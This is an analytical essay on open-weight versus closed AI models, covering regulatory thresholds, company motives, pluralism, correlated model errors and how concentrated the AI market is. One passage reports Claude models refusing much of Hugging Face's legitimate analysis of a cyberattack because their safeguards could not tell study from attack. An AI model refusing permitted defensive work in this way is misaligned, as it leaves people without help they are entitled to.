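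The exemption also ends when a small company succeeds. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls this a "regulatory cliff" and notes that open models have already passed the European Union's threshold. The rules would also apply to companies whose models are nearly as good as the leaders', which are the companies best able to take the leaders' customers.

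Supporters can answer that a company that reaches the threshold is no longer small. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and estimated that reaching that level would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. The invented $5 million compliance bill from the previous section would add only about 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run. That is probably not prohibitive, though a long wait for approval could do more damage.

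A fixed threshold also covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But the white paper points out that better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold could miss some of them. It suggests lowering the threshold over time. It also raises the possibility of minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount, because someone else could download such a model and train it further. Both changes would make the rules harder to evade, but they would also cover smaller developers, and the second would apply only to those who publish their weights. A threshold tied to the most capable models of the day, as in some of the rules Amodei favours, would burden small firms less.

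Anthropic also stands to gain from some of what it proposes. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that a stricter regime would probably entrench the company and weaken its competitors. Fortune reports that Yann LeCun made a similar charge after Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack, saying that people who wanted regulatory capture were "playing" legislators. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, a leading publisher of open-weight models at the time. Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys", according to Fortune (2025).

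The July post is better evidence than any of these statements because it deals with particular policies. Amodei opposed banning Chinese open-weight models for American businesses and acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic supports every restriction on its rivals. But in the same post he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and for action against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He said many of the companies doing this release open-weight models. Both measures may be justified on security grounds, as he argues, but they would also weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

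### Whether leaving AI alone would spread power

Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power even without regulation. Performance improves as developers spend more on computing, so companies with the most money and chips tend to lead. He thinks open-weight models help only partly, because somebody still has to pay to train and run them. Ma reports that he therefore sees them as shifting power towards whoever has the most computing capacity.

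If he is right, blocking regulation would leave a few companies in charge with nobody checking them. Kahn quotes Sacks's reply that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". But opposing centralisation does not prevent it, and the market he calls a duopoly formed without any federal licence.

Amodei's argument has a gap, because testing could add a second barrier and concentrate the market further, even though computing costs already concentrate it. Moving power from model developers to owners of computing capacity also matters, since customers can switch between hosts that offer the same open-weight model. Amodei himself wrote in July that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. His argument is strongest on the cost of training the next model, which open weights do much less to address.

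### Why a company might welcome a rule that binds its rivals

The economic case for testing rests on externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A factory that pollutes a river may not pay for the dead fish. Similarly, an AI developer earns the revenue from an early release but would bear only part of the harm if the model helped someone start an epidemic.

Suppose a company has a model ready for release, and three more months of testing would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the delay would save the public 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million. But if the company is worth $20 billion, it cannot lose more than that even if it is liable for all the damage, so the delay would save its owners at most 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million. If waiting costs the company $300 million, it will release the model now.

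Now suppose that $250 million of the cost of waiting is business the company would lose to rivals that released their models first. If a law made all of them wait, the delay would cost it only $50 million and save it $100 million. The company would not wait on its own, but it would be better off under a law that bound everyone. This invented example shows how a company could ask for regulation out of self-interest without expecting to gain on any competitor. That is another possible motive for requests that critics attribute to a desire to keep others out.

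It also helps explain why a company might not slow down on its own, as Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to do. A joint agreement would solve the incentive problem but could violate antitrust law. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, note that companies have had this trouble with agreements to reduce environmental damage, and suggest that competition authorities say in advance which AI safety agreements they will allow. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would not require an agreement between them.

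The calculation leaves out the loss to users, who would go without a better model for three months. If that loss came to more than $450 million in the example, the law would do more harm than good. A critic who thinks the chance of disaster is a hundredth of the figure used here would reject the law, because the public saving would fall to $5 million. Much of the disagreement about haste is therefore about how likely a disaster is and how much testing would reduce the risk.

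A uniform delay isn't always neutral between companies, either. A developer that already tests thoroughly would lose less time than one starting from scratch, and Anthropic may well expect to be in the first group. Companies outside the law's reach would lose no time. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to every model offered to people in a jurisdiction, wherever the developer is based, so that moving abroad brings no advantage in that market. This would not stop a Chinese company from gaining customers elsewhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons because it would also suffer from them.

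### Whether fewer companies would be more careful

Vipra and Korinek also argue that companies in a concentrated market may take more account of the risks they create, because they are under less pressure to release products quickly and cut spending on safety research. An accident that frightened the public away from AI would also cost a monopolist the whole industry's profits, whereas a company with a tenth of the market would lose only about a tenth of them. The paper also reports that some safety researchers think a small number of developers is easier to monitor. It says that in one scenario, monopoly under "a responsible AGI developer is preferable to breakneck competition". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every mental task a person can.

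The same paper gives reasons to expect the opposite. Monopoly profits could pay for more powerful models sooner. A company with more at stake in regulation has more reason to lobby, and can weaken the rules meant to restrain it. Vipra and Korinek also share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that one widely used model's flaws would spread to everything built on it. They do not measure these effects against each other, so their work does not support the claim that concentration makes AI safer overall.

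This argument is also awkward for anyone who claims that testing need not entrench the leading companies, because it suggests that entrenchment might be a good thing. A critic could quote it as proof of what safety advocates really want. But supporters of testing don't need it, because if a law makes every leading company take more care, the public doesn't have to rely on a monopolist's good judgement. Vipra and Korinek similarly expect the high cost of training to push the market for the most capable models towards monopoly anyway, and recommend keeping that market open to new competitors while holding the leading companies to strict safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities.

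### Whether an open model could pass

The same test can have very different consequences for open and closed models, even though Amodei's promise to apply the same tests to both sounds even-handed. The white paper shows how by sorting models into four groups according to risk. Developers could freely release a model with no severe risks. They could release one with uncertain risks if some precautions were in place, such as close monitoring for perhaps a year. They could release a model with some severe risks only with strong safeguards, and should not release one whose severe risks they could not control.

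The third group is the main difficulty for open models. The white paper's example is an assistant that can help develop vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. A closed developer could check its customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning and watch for misuse, but an open developer can't enforce any of this on people who have downloaded the weights. The white paper also recommends that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not releasing the weights until it seems safe. Under these standards, the closed version of the vaccine assistant could be sold, but the open version could not be released. Sacks's fear that open models would fail tests they have no way to pass is therefore justified for models of this kind.

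Supporters have a good reply: open and closed versions differ in how much danger they pose, so a test that ignored the difference would favour open developers. Amodei thinks testing should determine how much risk open models add, rather than the risk being assumed beforehand, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer. The Code reproduces a passage from his August post in which he supports testing open-weight models only as they get closer to the frontier, so most of them would not face the test.

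Legislators could still write the test unfairly. A test that failed every open model for lacking a monitoring system would measure how a model is released rather than how dangerous it is. A better test would estimate how much harm people could do with each model in practice. That means testing open models after someone has trained away their refusals, and accounting for users who get past a closed model's safeguards and thieves who steal its weights. For either kind of model, as the white paper recommends, the examiner would count only harm beyond what people could already do without it. An open model that matched one already available for download would then have little trouble passing.

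Amodei's June proposal also needs some adjustment. He would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, which makes little sense once a developer has published them. A law would have to end that duty once an open release has passed its tests.

The guest commentary in AI Frontiers is closer to Amodei's position than its criticism of thresholds suggests. It wants the law to permit powerful open models by default, but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision to release. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when results are uncertain. The commentary would let the developer go ahead unless there was confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that could not be reduced by less burdensome means. The white paper would add restrictions while the uncertainty lasted, including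 limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties, which an open developer cannot enforce.

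## The case that open and decentralised models preserve choice and pluralism

A test that blocked some open releases would take away powers that people have over a downloaded model but not over a rented one. Many defenders of open weights see those powers as the best protection against a few companies or officials deciding how AI behaves. They also expect open release to produce pluralism, with users able to choose among models that differ in values, behaviour and control. There is good evidence that open release gives users more control, but it is harder to establish that it also leads to a wider range of viewpoints.

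### What a hospital can do with the weights

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records. It can rent a closed model for $400,000 a year, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers for $300,000 in machines, electricity and staff. (The figures are invented.)

With the weights available, the hospital can leave its provider. Having that option helps the hospital even if it stays, because the provider can't charge much more than $300,000 plus whatever the closed model's better quality is worth to the hospital. The hospital would have to test a new model from the beginning if it switched to another closed provider, but not if it moved between hosts of the same open model.

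The hospital can also alter the model, for example by fine-tuning it on old summaries so that it learns the staff's abbreviations, or by stopping it from refusing questions about overdoses. The developer then no longer makes the final decision about which requests are acceptable. This mattered in an emergency in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack. They refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. Hugging Face could have used a less restricted Claude only if Anthropic had agreed to provide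 one.

Open weights let outsiders inspect a model instead of relying only on its developer's judgement. A hospital can test the model on a thousand past cases, and the results stay valid because the file changes only if the hospital changes it. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article by an employee of the open-model company Reflection, complains that closed developers design their own safety tests and grade their own work. But inspection has limits, because the weights alone explain little of a model's behaviour.

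Finally, the hospital can keep running the model after its developer has retired it, gone bankrupt or obeyed an order to withdraw it. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). A customer who had built a service on either model had to find a replacement, whereas a service built on a downloaded model would have kept working.

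This protection is weaker against the hospital's own government, which can forbid hospitals to use a model even though it can't erase every copy. A hospital that needs a licence and public money will obey, though a hobbyist with a computer at home might not. For large institutions, then, open weights mostly limit the power of developers and foreign governments.

The hospital also takes on work that a closed provider would do, such as securing the servers and noticing when the model is out of date. In return, it comes close to owning the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written by a blogger who calls himself neutral on the issue, describes open weights as the only way users can truly own an AI. He thinks they could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". But he concedes that these owners still can't improve on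 a model as a frontier company would. Decentralised training, in which many independent owners pool their computers, is an attempt to make that possible.

### The letter of July 2026

These arguments became a political campaign in July 2026, when American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, warned the administration on 22 July that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among the largest AI companies. Two days later, much larger companies joined the campaign with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose 25 initial signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

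The signatories argued that open weights create competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies as well as among model developers. A business could use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems. It could also keep its data and whatever it learned from using AI, and avoid being locked into one provider. They warned that reliance on a few closed models would create "single points of failure" and concentrate control of critical technology. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

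The signatories also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They wrote that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. According to Forlini, Amodei replied that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

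The list of signatories grew quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August and said that Microsoft had shepherded the letter. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell closed frontier models and the letter criticises dependence on such models.

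Forlini doubts that much of this is a matter of principle. Widely available models bring Nvidia more chip customers, which matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia's chips. Replit, a signatory that builds its product on other companies' models, would like cheaper ones, and its president said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI may want to discourage officials from deciding which models a company can sell, since it had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

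None of this makes the arguments wrong, and the public often shares a customer's interest in lower prices. But the letter is poor evidence that companies will keep publishing their best models, because the signatories did not promise to publish any weights.

### Monoculture

The World Economic Forum article gives two examples of single points of failure: a blight that spread through genetically similar American corn, and the worldwide computer outage of 2024, which began with the security company CrowdStrike, one of the letter's first 25 signatories. Open weights would help with failures like the outage, because hospitals running their own copies don't all install the same faulty update at the same moment. They would help less with failures like the blight, because a flaw in one popular model would still reach every organisation that downloaded it.

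*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even without the usual fear, a sudden shock that the algorithm handles badly. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list still available. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the recruiters, that both firms will rationally adopt even though both would hire better people on average if neither did.

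In an invented example, three applicants are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either of two firms. Each firm's recruiters rank the applicants correctly 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 53% of the time. Otherwise, the recruiters and the algorithm rank at random.

| Firm's own choice | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | $63,542 | $63,104 |
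| Algorithm | $64,729 | $63,250 |

Each figure is the average value of a firm's hire. The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it and get $63,250 instead of $63,542. They do worse because the second firm to hire uses the same ranking as the first. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, the second firm passes over that applicant too, whereas independent recruiters might have noticed the mistake.

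The loss is under 0.5% in this example, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. But every employer could still reject the same applicant, which is a concern even when the loss in average quality is small.

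### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using different models would solve these problems if the models erred independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. One had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models answering 14,042. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. In the collection of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the collection of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

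Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is worrying because people most want to use the more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

However, models can easily share wrong answers more often than they would by random guessing, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The test's answer key also contains some mistakes, so two models that agree on the right answer will sometimes be counted as making the same error. This would affect accurate models most. The true overlap is therefore probably smaller than the raw figures, though it is unlikely to disappear.

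Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But the firms all had the same job description, so if every model had ranked the applicants perfectly, all the firms would have interviewed the same quarter and 75% of applicants would have got none. The 20% figure shows that the models agree a good deal, but it doesn't show how many of the applicants without interviews deserved one.

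Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If *k* forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*r* of the error variance. For three models with *r* = 0.77, this fraction is 0.85, so averaging removes only 15% of the variance. With *r* = 0.2, a typical figure for people in earlier research, it would remove 53%. The human figure comes from different questions, and an event that surprises everybody makes any group's errors more correlated, so the real difference between models and people may be smaller.

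### Whether different models give different ideas

The best-known study of models' ideas and opinions, rather than their factual mistakes, is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models to the same request scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. In some cases two models from the same company wrote an identical motto.

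Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and vocabulary. Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, already had similarity scores of about 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

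Schaeffer and colleagues' own count of metaphors is harder to explain away. They found that 90% of the 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original data compared time to a river. They point out that this is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may simply reflect what people write. Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers for comparison.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with answers that volunteers had already written to the same 390 requests. The requests were in 13 languages, and volunteers had written about three answers to each request.

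| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that produced gibberish in some languages. Basque was the only language in which people resembled each other more than the models did.

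This is the most useful result for the argument about pluralism, because all the models were open-weight. Switching from one model to another closes a little over half of the gap in variety between a single model and a group of people. Choice among open models therefore adds variety, though less than asking several people would. The comparison has weaknesses. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and the check for length covered only repeated answers from one model. The comparison between different models also used only one similarity measure, while the comparison of repeated answers used several.

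How similar models appear also depends on what researchers measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that, across 18 models, two answers from the same model differed in length by an average of 486 characters, while two from different models differed by 1,511. None of these studies directly measures the range of moral or political views available, and two models could favour the same metaphor while disagreeing about abortion.

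Users of a closed model can get some variety by changing the prompt, without access to the weights. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or imagine being a poet, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

### Changing a model's politics

Open weights should help most where the developer has deliberately restricted what a model will discuss. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or answer with the government's position. This affects people outside China because most of the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 are Chinese, according to the World Economic Forum article.

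In February 2025 the search company Perplexity, later one of the letter's first signatories, published R1 1776, an altered version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Perplexity had asked experts to list about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, gathered about 40,000 prompts related to them, and trained the model further to answer factually. The company reported that, in its own tests, R1 1776 no longer avoided these subjects and reasoned roughly as well as the original. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered such questions, but that some refusals returned after the model was compressed. This is a practical problem because many people compress models to run them on cheaper machines. It also suggests that retraining may partly cover up a restriction without removing it.

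Fine-tuning can also shift a model's general political leaning. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 chat models a series of political questionnaires and found that most scored left of centre. He then produced left-leaning and right-leaning versions of an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on a modest amount of partisan text. He relied on OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which the company could have refused him or withdrawn. DeepSeek could not have stopped Perplexity from fine-tuning R1 once the model's weights were published.

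It is less clear how deep these changes go. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a small open model from Meta to follow instructions, adding a few metaphors to the training examples. One example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common, and it then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the subject. One example of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model needed five to seven repetitions to pick it up. They concluded that most of the sameness comes from the original large training run and that later training mainly brings it out. Metaphors aren't values, but the result suggests that a light adjustment will mostly strengthen tendencies a model already has. Altered versions of one model may also keep many of its habits, even when they disagree about politics.

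The Perplexity case is more relevant to the dispute over regulation than the studies of metaphors are. If a rule had let developers offer R1 only as a service, DeepSeek would have kept control over the model's political restrictions. But a government could also take an uncensored open model, train it to support official positions and require local companies to use that version.

### Three kinds of pluralism

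Whether a set of models is pluralistic depends partly on what each model should do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguished three aims for a single model. These can be illustrated with a hypothetical population in which 60% of people think doctors should help terminally ill patients to die, 30% think they should not and 10% are unsure.

A model with *Overton pluralism* gives one answer that sets out all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Open weights contribute little to this, since a closed developer can train a model to answer this way just as well. But they do let people who disagree with the developer about which positions are reasonable publish a version that covers more of them.

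Open weights have their clearest advantage in *steerable pluralism*, a model's ability to adopt a particular perspective on request, such as that of a Catholic or a libertarian. Closed models can often do this when instructed, but only as far as the developer allows. With the weights, a Catholic university could permanently train a Catholic perspective into the model, and the developer could not later forbid it.

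*Distributional pluralism* means that a model's answers vary as the population's do. If 60% of people would answer yes to a question, 30% would answer no and 10% would be unsure, the model should give those answers in roughly the same proportions when asked repeatedly. A model that always gives the majority's view fails this test badly, even though most people agree with each answer. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that the usual training for helpfulness and safety makes models worse at it. Open weights may help, because some developers also publish the base model, the version before that training. But Fortier and colleagues found that base models also favour certain answers when prompted to act as an assistant, so using the base model is unlikely to be enough.

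Open models can provide variety even if few people train their own. A church, a newspaper or a group of volunteers can alter a model once and publish the result, and anyone who prefers that version can then download it or ask a host to run it. Most people will probably still use whatever model comes with their phone or their employer's software.

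## How concentrated the AI market is, and the case for competition policy

A handful of companies supply the models behind most chatbots and office software, and they reached that position without any federal licensing law. Governments could use competition law to address this concentration instead of hoping to prevent it by leaving AI unregulated.

### From chips to chatbots

Some parts of the AI industry are more concentrated than others. Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train models, although Google designs its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced chips for both, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Vipra and Korinek described chip design and manufacturing as highly concentrated in 2023, but noted that high returns and government subsidies gave newcomers a strong incentive to enter.

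Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. They would add about 1,480 to the HHI if their shares were equal, and more if not. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, which would add at least 1,800. Both figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among Brookings' donors in 2023, so Brookings had no obvious motive to exaggerate their power.

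In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI systems, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third among model developers. The ranking doesn't measure sales, so it can't confirm Sacks's claim of a duopoly.

Consumer use is the hardest part of the market to measure. Vipra and Korinek compared visits to the leading chatbots' websites in July 2023 and found OpenAI clearly ahead. Microsoft's chatbot was part of its Bing search engine, so they had to estimate its use from the growth in Bing's traffic since January. Such estimates have become harder to make as more companies build models into existing products. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025, but many people use several chatbots, so that figure doesn't show its market share.

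### Who is in the 88% figure

The best figures are for businesses. In September 2026, the World Economic Forum article on open weights stated that three providers accounted for about 88% of American companies' use of models through APIs. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software use another's model.

The figure comes from *2025* (2025), an annual report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The report estimated Anthropic's share of spending at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Menlo asked 495 American executives and technical leaders how they divided their AI work among models. To estimate spending, it weighted their answers by the size of each application and compared them with published financial results where it could.

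The 88% is therefore a share of spending, although Menlo also called it a share of usage, and the World Economic Forum article repeated that wording. The two shares differ widely when some models are much cheaper than others. In Menlo's next survey, open-weight models had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

The figure also covers only API use by American companies that already use AI, so it excludes consumers, foreign businesses and the chatbot subscriptions that employers buy for their staff. Menlo's estimate of the total market omits spending on companies such as Fireworks, which run open-weight models for customers.

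The figure the article repeated was probably already out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, put Anthropic's share of API spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, for a total of 95%. Google's API sales may still have grown from the year before. Total business spending on AI grew from $33 billion to an annual rate of $177 billion, and if API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled.

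Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found a different leader when it surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that OpenAI received about 56% of those companies' spending on models. Each investor therefore found that a company it had invested in was ahead. Bias may have played a part, but the surveys also covered different customers. Andreessen Horowitz left out start-ups that make coding tools, and coding is Anthropic's strongest market.

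In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reported a trade publication's survey of the platforms that businesses mainly used to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's platform came first, and Anthropic's was well behind Google's.

| Survey | Sample | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
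|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, published January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Spending on models | – | about 56% | – |
| Marshall, August 2026 | 162 businesses | Main agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |

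### Working out the index

At Menlo's 2025 market shares, the three leaders contributed 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770 to the HHI. The other suppliers shared the remaining 12%, which would add 144 if they were one company and much less if they were many, so the index was between 2,770 and 2,914. The American antitrust agencies' December 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. By September 2026 the leaders' contribution had risen to 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, and the remaining 5% could add no more than 25.

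The two investors disagree about which company leads, but the market is highly concentrated by both sets of figures. Surveys of a few hundred people can easily be wrong by several percentage points, but errors of that size would not change this conclusion, because a company with more than about 42% of a market puts the index above 1,800 by itself. Andreessen Horowitz's 56% for OpenAI implies an index above 3,100, however the rest of the market is divided.

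The definition of the market affects measured concentration more than survey error does. Open-weight models would have a 19% share if the market were measured by usage instead of spending. If the three leaders divided the other 81% equally, they would still contribute about 2,190 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index would probably be lower for a worldwide market that included Chinese customers, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China.

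### Few companies, frequent changes of leader

The leading company can change even when a market has a high concentration index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one measure of capability. On that measure, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch was counting models, so the total may include cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one.

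Menlo's estimates show turnover in sales as well.

| Share of business API spending | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 2,693 |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 4,067 |

OpenAI led the market in 2023 but had lost nearly half its share by 2025, while Anthropic's share more than tripled. Even so, the market remained concentrated, and the three companies' contribution to the index hardly changed.

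A company can have most or even all of a market and still face competition that keeps its price down, if its customers have a good alternative. For example, a hospital that could run its own model limits what a provider can charge it, even if the hospital never switches.

Recent events fit this description. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes how OpenAI gained on Anthropic in 2026. Businesses with rising bills found they did not need the most advanced model for most tasks and moved some work to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Others disliked the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

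The same survey found that switching was becoming more expensive. A company that has adapted its prompts, tests and internal software to one model has to repeat much of that work for another. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how software connected to GPT-3.5. Agents may make switching even harder, because an agent platform also connects the model to a company's files and programs. Of the 75 businesses in Marshall's survey that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 had made them their main platform. But businesses don't always come to rely on the agent tools they use, since only 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's had made them their main platform.

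Competition between a few companies also does more to hold down prices than to spread decision-making power. If two companies traded the lead every seven weeks, customers might get better and cheaper models, but the same two companies would still decide what the best models refuse to do.

### Why so few companies can compete

Vipra and Korinek attribute market concentration mainly to the cost of training a model, which a developer pays before it has any customers. Copying the finished model is nearly free, and answering each question is cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $100 a year. In the first year, a company with ten million customers has an average cost of $200 per customer. A newcomer with one million customers averages $1,100, so it can't match the larger company's price without losing money.

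Vipra and Korinek say that a single producer would be most efficient on cost alone, because several companies training similar models duplicate the expense. They don't recommend this, since a monopolist could raise prices. They expected intense competition among developers of less advanced models, which cost less to train and which more engineers have the skills to build.

Serving each customer costs money and takes computing power, so a leader without enough chips cannot take the whole market, however good its model is. Mint reports that demand for Anthropic's coding tool was so strong in spring 2026 that the company had frequent outages and ran short of computing power. Such shortages give rivals a chance to pick up the customers the leader can't serve.

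Rapid turnover may also keep newcomers out, even though it is a sign of competition. A model that leads for seven weeks has little time to earn back its training cost, so a company that wants to stay near the front must keep paying for new ones. Menlo estimates that companies were spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models in 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the firm's survey. To compete, a newcomer would need to raise enough money for more than one training run.

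A model's wide range of uses adds to the advantage of size. The same model can plan a holiday or look for errors in software, so a company that has paid for training can enter many businesses at little extra cost. Vipra and Korinek warned that leading developers might extend their power into the applications built on their models, and this seems to be happening in coding. According to Menlo, sales of the leading laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the market reached $10 billion. The laboratories' share thus rose from about 23% to about 71%. Independent companies became much weaker relative to their own suppliers, although Menlo presents the figures as good news for them because their sales nearly tripled.

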